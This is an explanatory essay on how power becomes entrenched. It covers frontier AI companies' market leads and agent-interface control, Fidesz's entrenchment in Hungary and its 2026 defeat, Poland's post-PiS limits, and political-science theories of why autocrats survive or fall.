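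But a few companies can compete closely, even overtaking one another every month, in a market that no newcomer could afford to enter. Much of the cost of a frontier model is sunk. A company can stop renting chips, but it can't recover what it spent on a training run that produced a mediocre model. Epoch researchers calculated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) observes that large firms benefit from this combination of a high upfront cost and a comparatively low cost of serving each additional customer.

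Rapid turnover among AI models can discourage new companies from entering the market. A model that costs $1 billion to develop and stays competitive for two years must earn an average of $500 million a year above its running costs to break even. If rivals surpass it in six months, it must earn the full $1 billion in that time. A single failure may bankrupt a newcomer, whereas a company with other profitable businesses can survive several.

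Chips are another bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A shortage at any of these firms favours customers who have already reserved supply, who are typically the largest.

Two recent entrants show that the barrier is high, but that people with a great deal of money and expertise can clear it. xAI started in 2023 and briefly led the rankings less than two years later, but Elon Musk founded it and it had raised billions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost only about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it.

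Nor does a lead in quality move customers very fast. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recorded Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025:

| Assistant | Queries per day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | over 200 million |
| Gemini | 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

ChatGPT handled about 70 percent of these queries when it had no lasting advantage in quality. Habit probably explains some of that share, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes it harder for users to switch. The table also shows that newcomers could be used tens of millions of times a day without displacing the leader.

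### Could AI research make a lead permanent?

AI companies' leads might be short today only because people still do much of the research. If a company's AI could improve the next version of itself, having the best model would help the company build the best successor.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets AI do more research on the same chips. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. If *r* is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI improves, and progress slows unless the company adds chips.

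Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48.

Self-sustaining research can turn a modest lead into a commanding one, even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. When software efficiency doubles every 12 months, the rival is half a doubling behind. Once it doubles every three months, the rival is two doublings behind, and the leader's software is four times as efficient. If progress is slowing, the rival's disadvantage shrinks instead.

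Eth and Davidson thought it plausible that *r* exceeds 1, but the estimates came from past progress in a few areas of software and were very uncertain. Research also needs experiments, and a shortage of chips to run them could slow progress. Followers can learn from published papers, hire the leader's staff or train their own models on the answers of the leader's model. If the leader sells access to its model, followers can also use it for their own research.

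A company could prevent the last of these by keeping its best model for internal use. The public rankings would then understate its lead, so frequent changes at the top are weaker evidence than they seem that a leader can be displaced. Measurements inside the companies would be more informative, especially measurements of whether research keeps accelerating with the same number of chips and staff.

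### Control of the interface

A company can also shut out alternatives by changing the systems they run on. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) compares four older technologies that promised to act for their users, including ad blockers and spam filters, to predict what might happen to AI agents.

Early ad blockers relied on lists of advertising addresses that volunteers maintained and anyone could copy or change. A browser extension used the lists to inspect each request a web page made and cancel the unwanted ones. In 2019 Google, the largest seller of the ads being blocked, announced Manifest V3, a new design for Chrome extensions. An extension now has to give the browser a limited set of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Chrome could no longer run the volunteers' lists in full, even though the lists survived and Google didn't ban any ad blocker.

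Google said the change would improve security and speed. The claim had some merit, since the old design gave malicious extensions broad powers and about 90 percent of the blocking rules in the main list went unused in ordinary browsing. Developers also disagree about how much blocking power Chrome users lost. Firefox kept the old design, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. Dissatisfied users can therefore switch browsers, but that doesn't change the rules for those who stay on Chrome.

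Spam filtering shows that people can lose control while getting better service. Volunteers once published lists of abusive senders, and others could dispute the entries. Large email providers later replaced these lists with classifiers trained on data that only they had. Much less spam reached inboxes, but small senders could no longer find out why their messages had disappeared. Gamba and colleagues don't claim that the improvement required this loss, and their four chosen cases can't show how common the pattern is.

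They see an early version of it in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI agents to outside tools and services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's highest-paying members, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, make up its governing board, which controls the budget and membership criteria. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but user groups have no formal standing and cannot appeal decisions that harm them.

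These companies are rivals, yet they share an interest in how much freedom outsiders' agents will have. The protocol is openly licensed, so a developer can still run an independent agent on it. But most agents run on their provider's computers, and the provider decides which services they may call. A new shopping or travel service may have to persuade a few AI companies to let their agents use it before it can compete for customers.

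## How did Hungary's government entrench itself, and why did it still lose in 2026?

A governing party with enough seats can redesign the system its rivals have to use. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, did this in Hungary after winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It won two-thirds again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. On 12 April 2026 it lost to Tisza, which won two-thirds of the seats in its first parliamentary election. Hungary is a good test of entrenchment because Fidesz lost public support while its rules and appointees were still in place.

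### The two-thirds majority of 2010

Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally, KDNP, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010, after eight years of Socialist-led government had ended in scandal and a financial crisis. Electoral rules that Fidesz had not written gave the two parties 263 of 386 seats, just over two-thirds. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum, so the two parties needed no opposition votes to rewrite it.

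Hungary's Fidesz government began with the courts. In late 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a 98 percent tax on public employees' severance pay, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. Fidesz then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many of the most senior. It also dismissed the head of the Supreme Court, András Baka, who had criticised its judicial reforms. European courts later ruled against both the lower retirement age and Baka's dismissal, but he never got his post back.

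A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in January 2012. According to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), parliament also needs a two-thirds vote to change around 60 other laws, which govern bodies such as the courts and the election authorities. These "cardinal laws" are a form of formal entrenchment. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, notes that two-thirds rules normally push parties to compromise, but Fidesz had two-thirds of the seats and didn't need to. A successor with 110 of 199 seats could govern from day to day but could not change the cardinal laws.

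Fidesz also gave its appointees terms that would outlast an election defeat. The Princeton legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele lists many of them in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026). The next election after 2026 is due in 2030.

| Office held by a Fidesz appointee in April 2026 | End of term |
|---|---|
| President of the republic | 2029 |
| Chair of the Fiscal Council | 2029 |
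| President of the Supreme Court | 2030 |
| Head of the media regulator | 2030 |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 |
| Seven elected members of the National Election Commission | 2031 |
| Head of the State Audit Office | 2034 |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 |

Some of these officials could also help bring down a new government. The Fundamental Law gave a veto over the budget to the Fiscal Council, which consists of its chair, the central bank governor and the head of the audit office. If parliament fails to pass a budget by 31 March, the president can dissolve it and call an election. Two council members and a friendly president could therefore force an election in a new government's first year. Scheppele calls this a trap door, built in case Orbán ever lost.

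### How votes became seats

Fidesz also replaced the electoral system. Since 2014 Hungarians have elected 106 members of parliament in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. Fidesz abolished the second round that the old system had held in most districts, which had let opposition voters unite behind whichever opposition candidate did best in the first.

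Votes cast in the districts also affect how the national list seats are divided. Suppose that in one district candidate A wins the seat with 30,000 votes, while B gets 20,000 and C gets 5,000. The votes for B and C go to their parties' national lists as compensation for losing, which is common in systems that mix districts with lists. Hungary's rules compensate the winner too. A needed only 20,001 votes to beat B, so A's party list receives the other 9,999. Officials add all these votes to those cast directly for the lists, then divide the 93 list seats in rough proportion to the totals.

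The official results show how much the largest party gained overall.

| Year | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz–KDNP | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | +15 |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | +22 |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | +18 |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | +14 |
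| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% | +18 |

The new rules mattered most in 2014. Fidesz's share of the vote fell by almost eight points, but it won 96 of the 106 districts because a left-wing alliance and the nationalist party Jobbik divided the votes against it. Under strict proportional representation it would not have had even a simple majority, but it got exactly 133 seats, the minimum for amending the constitution. Compensation for winners gives several extra seats to a party that wins nearly every district, so without it Fidesz would almost certainly have fallen short of 133.

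Fidesz lost that supermajority in by-elections in 2015, and the next year it failed by two votes to pass a constitutional amendment on migration. But it kept everything it had entrenched, because the opposition was far short of the two-thirds majority needed to undo it.

Other rules helped Fidesz in particular. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) explains that rural districts, where Fidesz was strongest, had fewer voters than urban ones, so a rural seat took fewer votes to win. In 2024 parliament redrew many districts without independent experts and cut Budapest, an opposition stronghold, from 18 seats to 16. Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who mostly supported Fidesz, could vote by post, while Hungarians who had moved abroad but kept an address in Hungary had to go to an embassy or consulate. From 2022, parties outside parliament no longer had a vote on the National Election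 Commission, which rules on complaints, and this later excluded Tisza.

### Control of media and public contracts

Fidesz's other advantages came from money and publicity. Scheppele estimates that its loyalists took over 80 percent of Hungary's media outlets. In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 of them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Public television and radio followed the party's line. The state also advertised heavily in friendly outlets, which gave their owners a financial reason to keep supporting the party.

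Public contracts worked in a similar way. Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and a childhood friend of Orbán's, became the richest man in Hungary while his companies won large state contracts. Lajos Simicska, who had managed Fidesz's finances for years, broke with Orbán in 2015, and his companies then lost state business. Days after the 2018 election, he announced the closure of his newspaper, *Magyar Nemzet*. He then sold his businesses, and a pro-government publisher revived the title the next year. Wealthy supporters who saw this had good reason not to finance the opposition.

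According to Scheppele, nearly all village mayors were loyal to Fidesz, and some bought votes or threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might stop supporting the party.

### Why Fidesz lost

Hungary's economy had been doing badly for years by 2026. Inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest rate in the European Union, and growth then stalled. Hispán also cites falling living standards and deteriorating public services as grievances. Fidesz was partly responsible for these problems. From December 2022 the EU withheld billions of euros over corruption and the government's control of the courts, so capturing institutions undermined the government by costing it money it could have spent on voters. However, other countries without frozen funds also had high inflation in those years.

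A challenger to the government emerged from a scandal in February 2024, when Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. Novák resigned, and so did Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister. Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, a Fidesz member for about twenty years, gave up his government-related posts, accused the regime of using patriotism to hide massive corruption, and took over a little-known party, Tisza. In June Tisza won nearly 30 percent of the vote in the European Parliament election.

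Being a conservative from inside Fidesz probably helped Magyar. He knew how the party's electoral machine worked, and lifelong Fidesz voters could support him without moving to the left. Since government-controlled media gave him no airtime, he used social media and spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. Earlier opposition leaders had rarely campaigned outside the big cities.

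The authorities tried to stop Magyar. A prosecutor sought to charge him with a minor offence, but the European Parliament refused to lift his immunity as a member. Someone released a photograph of a hotel bed and hinted that a sex tape would follow. Magyar's supporters flooded the internet with AI-made pictures of Orbán in bed with other politicians, and the tape never appeared. Scheppele thinks nobody could have told a real video from the fakes.

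Almost all of the opposition vote went to Tisza. Most smaller parties withdrew, and only five parties registered national lists, the fewest since 1990. Fidesz may have encouraged this. A party needed candidates in at least 71 districts to register a list, which was hard for small parties and so pushed their voters towards a single rival.

A united opposition was not enough on its own, though. Six parties ran together in 2022 and still lost by about 20 percentage points. They disagreed on many issues, and many of them had governed badly or lost repeatedly, whereas Tisza was new and had one leader.

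Turnout rose from 69.6 percent in 2022 to a record 79.6 percent in 2026. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* reports that it rose most in districts where Tisza expected to do well, which suggests that the party attracted people who had not voted before. But Fidesz's list votes also fell, from about 3.06 million in 2022 to 2.46 million in 2026, so many of its earlier voters must have changed sides or stayed at home.

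Orbán conceded that night. Fidesz had tilted the contest heavily, but it had not banned its main opponent or falsified the count. OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), a statement by international observers, found that candidates could campaign freely but did not compete on fair terms. Unfair advantages can help a party beat a slightly more popular rival, but they help much less against one who is ahead by nearly 15 points. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, takes the result as evidence that such regimes are more vulnerable than they look.

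### How the rules helped Tisza

In the final count, Tisza won 141 seats, Fidesz 52 and the far-right party Our Homeland six, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Early reports had given Tisza 138.

If the three parties had divided all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a comfortable majority but 24 short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. Most of its additional seats came from the districts, where it won about nine in ten with 55 percent of the vote. Tisza also benefited from compensation for winners, which added almost all of its district candidates' nationwide lead of 1.1 million votes over Fidesz to its list votes. A rough calculation from the national totals suggests that this added about six seats. Without them, Tisza would have had around 135, barely enough to amend the constitution.

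Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the 2026 result a mirror image of 2022. In both years the winner took a little over half the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz had designed the electoral rules to favour the largest party, assuming it would always be the largest. The rules made Fidesz harder to defeat, since a rival needed to win the countryside, but they also gave a rival that did so the power to undo everything else Fidesz had put in place.

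The officials with long terms were a better safeguard for Fidesz, because they did not depend on how people voted in 2026. If the election had been close, they could have stayed for years and blocked much of what Tisza wanted to do.

### What the new government has undone

Magyar took office in May and told President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office in 2024, to resign by the end of the month. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but the president can send laws back to parliament or refer them to the Constitutional Court. Magyar also asked the heads of the main courts, the prosecutor general and the head of the media council to resign, but they refused.

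Tisza then began to amend the constitution. In mid-June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past terms, so Orbán can't return to the post. Bayer (2026) points out in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the limit also applies to Magyar.

In late May, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to assess the dispute. In June he asked Hungary's Constitutional Court to clarify how parliament may amend the constitution. According to Balaton Zeitung's *Präsident akzeptiert Entscheidung des Verfassungsgerichts*, seven judges declared a conflict of interest, which left too few to decide. Even with enough judges, the court could not have reviewed the content of constitutional amendments. Fidesz had barred it from doing so in 2013, and that rule now protected Tisza.

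On 13 July parliament passed a much larger amendment, the seventeenth, by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and KDNP stayed away. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* sets out its contents:

- Sulyok's term ended the day after the amendment took effect.
- Constitutional judges must retire at 70, an age limit that had applied in the past.
- Anyone who has been a member of parliament for 12 years, or has won a seat in three elections, can no longer stand.
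- The Constitutional Court regained the power to review budget and tax laws.
- The Fiscal Council lost its veto over the budget.
- Fewer laws now require a two-thirds majority.
- A new national office will recover misused public assets.

According to news.at's *Präsident droht Amtsenthebung*, the retirement age affected four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. As prosecutor general, Polt had never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. Fidesz says five judges were removed.

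Sulyok signed the amendment reluctantly and left office on 20 July. On 11 August parliament voted 140 to 6 to make András Baka the new president. Fidesz had dismissed him as chief justice in 2011. By then the government had suspended the news service of public television and radio, which Magyar called a propaganda factory, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics accused of intimidating journalists and opponents (WTOP News' *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026)).

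### Poland without a supermajority

Poland shows what might have happened if Tisza had won only 109 seats. The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed there from 2015 to 2023 and took control of the public media, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary. It never had the votes to rewrite the constitution, so its hold on the state was shallower than Fidesz's. But the coalition that replaced it under Donald Tusk doesn't have those votes either. The coalition holds 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the vote, or 276 if everyone votes.

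Poland's president in 2023 was an ally of PiS. Tusk's coalition narrowly lost the 2025 presidential election, and the new president is also close to PiS. The Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS filled with its supporters, can strike down even the laws he signs. The Venice Commission also objected to the Tusk government's first plans to reform the judiciary. Scheppele considers this objection far too formalistic, because the commission had earlier told PiS not to pass the laws that the reform would have set aside.

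Poland's new government took over public television in December 2023 without passing a new law. It replaced the managers and then, after the president vetoed the broadcaster's funding, put the company into liquidation. Its opponents said this was illegal. Scheppele finds that the government has made only modest gains three years into its four-year term. Since neither country's old guard left voluntarily, much of the difference lies in the number of seats each new government won. Hungary's order was more deeply entrenched, but it was easier to dismantle because the winner had enough votes in parliament.

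### Does this restore the rule of law or repeat the method?

Critics of the July amendment include organisations that spent years criticising Orbán. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the new government has a mandate to undo the damage, but objects to its methods. The public had five days to comment on the proposal, and the government bypassed the impeachment process already in the constitution. Forcing out judges through a new retirement age also resembles what Fidesz did in 2011.

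Sulyok objected that parliament had written a law to remove one person. He said he had never obstructed the legislature and was ready to work with the new government. Magyar Nemzet's *Abszolút önkény* (2026) quotes the constitutional lawyer Péter Hack, a former liberal politician, who argued that no European country had removed a president in this way since 1950. Fidesz calls the changes tyrannical and says the limits on members of parliament restrict voters' freedom to choose.

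Baka, who had lost his own post to such methods, defended the amendment before he became president. He says in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* that a country with a functioning rule of law could not use such extraordinary measures, but that Hungary had become a captured state. He argues that officials like Sulyok were there to help the old system survive an election defeat rather than to limit the government's power. Scheppele similarly argues that none of these officials had resisted Fidesz in the name of checks and balances, and that they invoked the idea only after it lost.

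Impeachment was also a weaker alternative than it sounds. The Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have decided the case. Impeachment can remove a president for deliberately breaking the law, but the complaint against Sulyok was mainly that he had signed whatever Fidesz sent him. Still, Tisza could have consulted for longer, and it has set a precedent for any future party with two-thirds of the seats to dismiss a president it dislikes.

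The argument is easier to judge if we ask whether each change makes the new government easier or harder to replace. Ending the Fiscal Council's veto and reducing the number of two-thirds laws undo entrenchment because they will help any later government, including one led by Fidesz. Restoring the court's power over budgets also undoes entrenchment, because it restrains Tisza itself, provided that independent judges fill the vacant seats.

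The term limits are harder to defend. Orbán sat in parliament from 1990 until 2026, when he declined to take up the seat he had just won. He and several other prominent Fidesz members now can't stand again, while Tisza's MPs, nearly all of them newcomers, can stay until 2038. The rule formally applies to everyone, but in the elections due in 2030 and 2034 it will mostly exclude Tisza's experienced opponents. Voters had also just shown that they could remove Orbán from power without term limits.

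Suspending the public news service removed an unfair advantage, because the service had worked for one party. But a government that can suspend the service can also decide who runs its replacement, and viewers will be able to judge the replacement only when it covers Tisza's own failures.

The Venice Commission planned an urgent opinion on Sulyok's removal, then postponed it to October, and had not adopted one by 27 November. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the commission will consider the removal at its session on 11 and 12 December. At the government's request, it will also consider questions about the new constitution that Tisza plans to write. The commission's opinions are advisory, and Baka has been president since August.

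The electoral law will be a harder test of Tisza's intentions, because the party now benefits from the rules Fidesz wrote. ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary* lists a new electoral system among Scheppele's most urgent reforms, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had already called for a complete overhaul after the 2026 election. If the rules stay as they are, Fidesz or another party could again win the power to rewrite the constitution with 45 percent of the vote against a divided opposition.

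## Why do some autocrats become almost impossible to remove?

Orbán left office because he lost an election and had not falsified the count. Autocrats who never risk an honest count still depend on soldiers, officials and party leaders to arrest demonstrators, collect taxes and guard the palace. These people can bring an autocrat down by refusing to do this work or by turning on him. He becomes very hard to remove when they can't act against him or no longer dare to.

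### Why supporters stay loyal

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. *S* is the size of the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. *W* is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The selectorate in a democracy is the electorate, while in a one-party state it might be the party's members, with a winning coalition of a few hundred generals and officials.

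The size of the coalition affects what a leader buys with public money. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead give each of them $100 in cash, and they will prefer the cash. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, each would get $20, so the cash and the public good are worth the same to them. Leaders with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out bribes, monopolies and jobs.

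Supporters are more loyal when the ruler's coalition is small compared with the selectorate. A challenger has to lure some of them away and will promise them a great deal, but once in office he can replace them with others from the selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is *W/S*, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. If *S* is 10,000, the chance is 1 percent when *W* is 100 and 40 percent when *W* is 4,000.

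A simplified example without public goods shows how much this helps the ruler with 100 supporters. Suppose the government collects $100 million a year, and supporters value all later years together at nine times the present one. The challenger can offer his whole first year's revenue, which is $1 million for each of 100 supporters. The incumbent can match that by paying them about $101,000 each a year, because a loyal supporter expects the payments to continue, while a defector would almost certainly get nothing after the first year. With 4,000 supporters, the challenger can offer $25,000 each, and the incumbent has to pay about $3,900 each a year.

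In symbols, if revenue is *R*, the incumbent must pay each supporter an amount *g* such that:

10*g* = *R/W* + 9(*W/S*)*g*

The left side is what a supporter gets by staying, and the right side is what he gets by defecting. The ruler with 100 supporters keeps about $90 million a year for himself, and the ruler with 4,000 keeps about $84 million. If defectors could be certain of a place in the new coalition, the incumbent would have to spend everything.

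So a ruler does best with a small winning coalition (*W*) and a large selectorate (*S*). A rigged election in which every adult votes comes close to this, because millions of people could in principle replace the few hundred whose support the ruler needs. Those few hundred would prefer a small selectorate, because they would be harder to replace. The ruler also can't shrink the coalition to nothing while he needs people to do the work of government, though machines might one day do some of it.

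### The trouble with measuring coalitions

Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues tested the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and reported that larger coalitions brought higher government spending, faster growth and longer lives. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in the statistics. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. An ordinary regression attributes their shared variation to neither. The book used a technique that attributed all of it to coalition size, which produces the same estimate as leaving democracy out of the analysis.

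When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results failed. In 28, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and in five it was significant but in the opposite direction. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending. The book had also estimated that living under the largest type of coalition added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too high.

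The measurements are an even bigger problem for the argument about loyalty. The book derived *W* and *S* from common measures of democracy, not from counts of the generals and officials each ruler needed. In the data, *W* and *W/S* are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, so researchers can't tell whether supporters are loyal because they are few or because many others could replace them. The theory may still be right about loyalty, since Clarke and Stone re-examined policies rather than how long rulers survive, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it first appeared.

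### Who removes autocrats

Rulers also try to become less dependent on the people who put them in power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik calls the resulting conflict "the problem of authoritarian power-sharing". Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by means other than a natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. Svolik could establish how 303 of them lost it.

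| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts every removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders were still the main danger even when Svolik excluded leaders who had lasted less than a year.

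The categories can overlap. When crowds turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, the army at first obeyed orders to use force against them, then refused. Without that refusal, the uprising might have failed. Even so, the table shows that a ruler who has made himself safe from his own allies has dealt with the most common threat.

### How a ruler escapes his allies

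In a dictatorship, no independent court can make the ruler keep his promises to his allies. His allies can restrain him only by threatening to rebel, and the threat works only if he believes they might win.

Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 to him. A successful rebellion would preserve it, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. If a rebellion has an 80 percent chance of success, he will tolerate losing up to 20 rather than join one. The ruler takes 15, perhaps by putting a friend in command of the capital's garrison. That also cuts a rebellion's chance of success to 60 percent, so the ally will now tolerate losing 40 in total. The ruler can take another 20 and use it to weaken his allies again, and after a few rounds a rebellion is hopeless.

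Allies who saw where this was heading would want to rebel over the first 15. But they often can't tell a power grab from an ordinary appointment, because dictatorships do so much in secret. Each ally would also prefer the others to take the risk of acting first.

The ruler also takes a risk, because some of his grabs for power will provoke a successful rebellion. If rulers needed four grabs to become all-powerful, and each had an even chance of bringing them down, about 6 percent would survive all four. Svolik therefore expects all-powerful rulers to be rare, but to appear in every kind of dictatorship.

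Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Joseph Stalin was the most powerful of several Soviet leaders before the purges of the 1930s, and could decide any official's fate after them. Established autocrats usually lose power for reasons other than a challenge from their inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad fled a rebel offensive in 2024.

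### Does a long reign make a ruler safer?

According to *What went wrong for Mugabe?*, the risk of a coup falls the longer a dictator has ruled and is lower for rulers aged 65 and over. Since the Second World War, eighty dictators have died in office of natural causes.

This fits Svolik's model, but weak rulers falling early could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all new dictators have a 40 percent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average risk is 22.5 percent in the first year. After five years, most of the vulnerable ones have fallen and the average risk among the survivors is about 8 percent, even though no individual dictator's risk has changed.

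Better evidence would show rulers weakening their rivals when they have the chance. For *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga collected data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. She argues that a coup, successful or failed, temporarily leaves elites less able to organise against the ruler, and finds strong evidence that rulers use this opening to consolidate power. So rulers' actions in office probably explain at least some of the fall in risk.

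Even an autocrat who has ruled for decades can be removed. In November 2017, after 37 years in power in Zimbabwe, the 93-year-old Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, and seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. He had misjudged how much power his allies still had, and the army detained him within days.

### Personal control

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz examined how rulers take power from their allies in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). They scored dictatorships on eight signs of personal control, including whether the ruler personally commands the security services, promotes officers for their loyalty, and chooses the ruling party's leadership. Rulers tended to gain more control when the group that had seized power was divided, because they could win over some factions and use them against the rest. A disciplined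 party or army can instead bargain with the ruler as one body.

In *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009), Geddes applies similar reasoning to rulers who depend on soldiers. Commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a ruler who consults them and threaten to remove one who doesn't, so the ruler does best by sharing power with them. If an army is undisciplined, its commanders can't guarantee what their officers will do, so the ruler gains less by bargaining with them.

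Insiders still try to remove rulers who have gained personal control, but their methods change. Poliscidata, a website on political analysis, summarises *Reshaping the Threat Environment*, a study of autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Where rulers had little personal control, insiders replaced them and kept the regime. Where rulers had moderate control, insiders turned to coups that overthrew the regime, and where control was greatest, they relied increasingly on assassination. This partly qualifies Svolik's claim that established autocrats have nothing to fear from their inner circle, because allies who can no longer organise a rebellion may still find one person willing to kill the ruler.

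A ruler who has weakened every institution around him tends to leave a weak regime behind, so he may be entrenched even though the order he heads is not. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that dictatorships in which the dictator held strong personal control were less likely to outlast him.

### Regimes born in revolution

In June 1941 German armies were overrunning the western Soviet Union, partly because Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of an invasion. He withdrew to his country house. Members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, came to see him uninvited and reportedly found him alone in the dark. He apparently expected them to arrest him, but they left him in charge.

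In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) use this episode to introduce regimes that can survive almost any failure. They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below that involves mass mobilisation and the collapse of the old state, and that rapidly transforms society. This excludes military coups and the mostly peaceful revolutions of 1989. By their count, only 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 began this way, including those in the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam, Iran and Mexico.

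In their estimates, 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. In any year, a revolutionary regime was about a fifth as likely to break down as another autocracy. The advantage remained when they took account of wealth, growth, oil and whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single person ruled.

Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the enemies that revolutions make. A new government that seizes land or attacks a religion provokes resistance at home and abroad, often including war. If the government survives, fighting that resistance helps to give it three advantages. Its leaders have fought together and stay united, its army and police are loyal because the revolutionaries built them, and it has destroyed the organisations that might have led an opposition, such as landowners' associations and independent churches.

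With only 20 cases, a few different outcomes would noticeably change the percentages. War also destroys some of these regimes, as when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge. And movements able to win a revolution may have been unusually disciplined before these wars, so war may get some credit for strengths they already had. But the regimes' durability isn't just a result of overlooking short-lived ones. Levitsky and Way also searched for revolutionary governments that collapsed within their first year and found only two, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919.

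A regime can last even when its rulers are replaced. Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted from 1915 to 2000, and for most of that time its presidents stepped down after a single term. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev and kept the system. Mugabe's party, which had grown out of a guerrilla war against white minority rule, replaced him with the vice-president he had dismissed.

### Why fear deprives rulers of information

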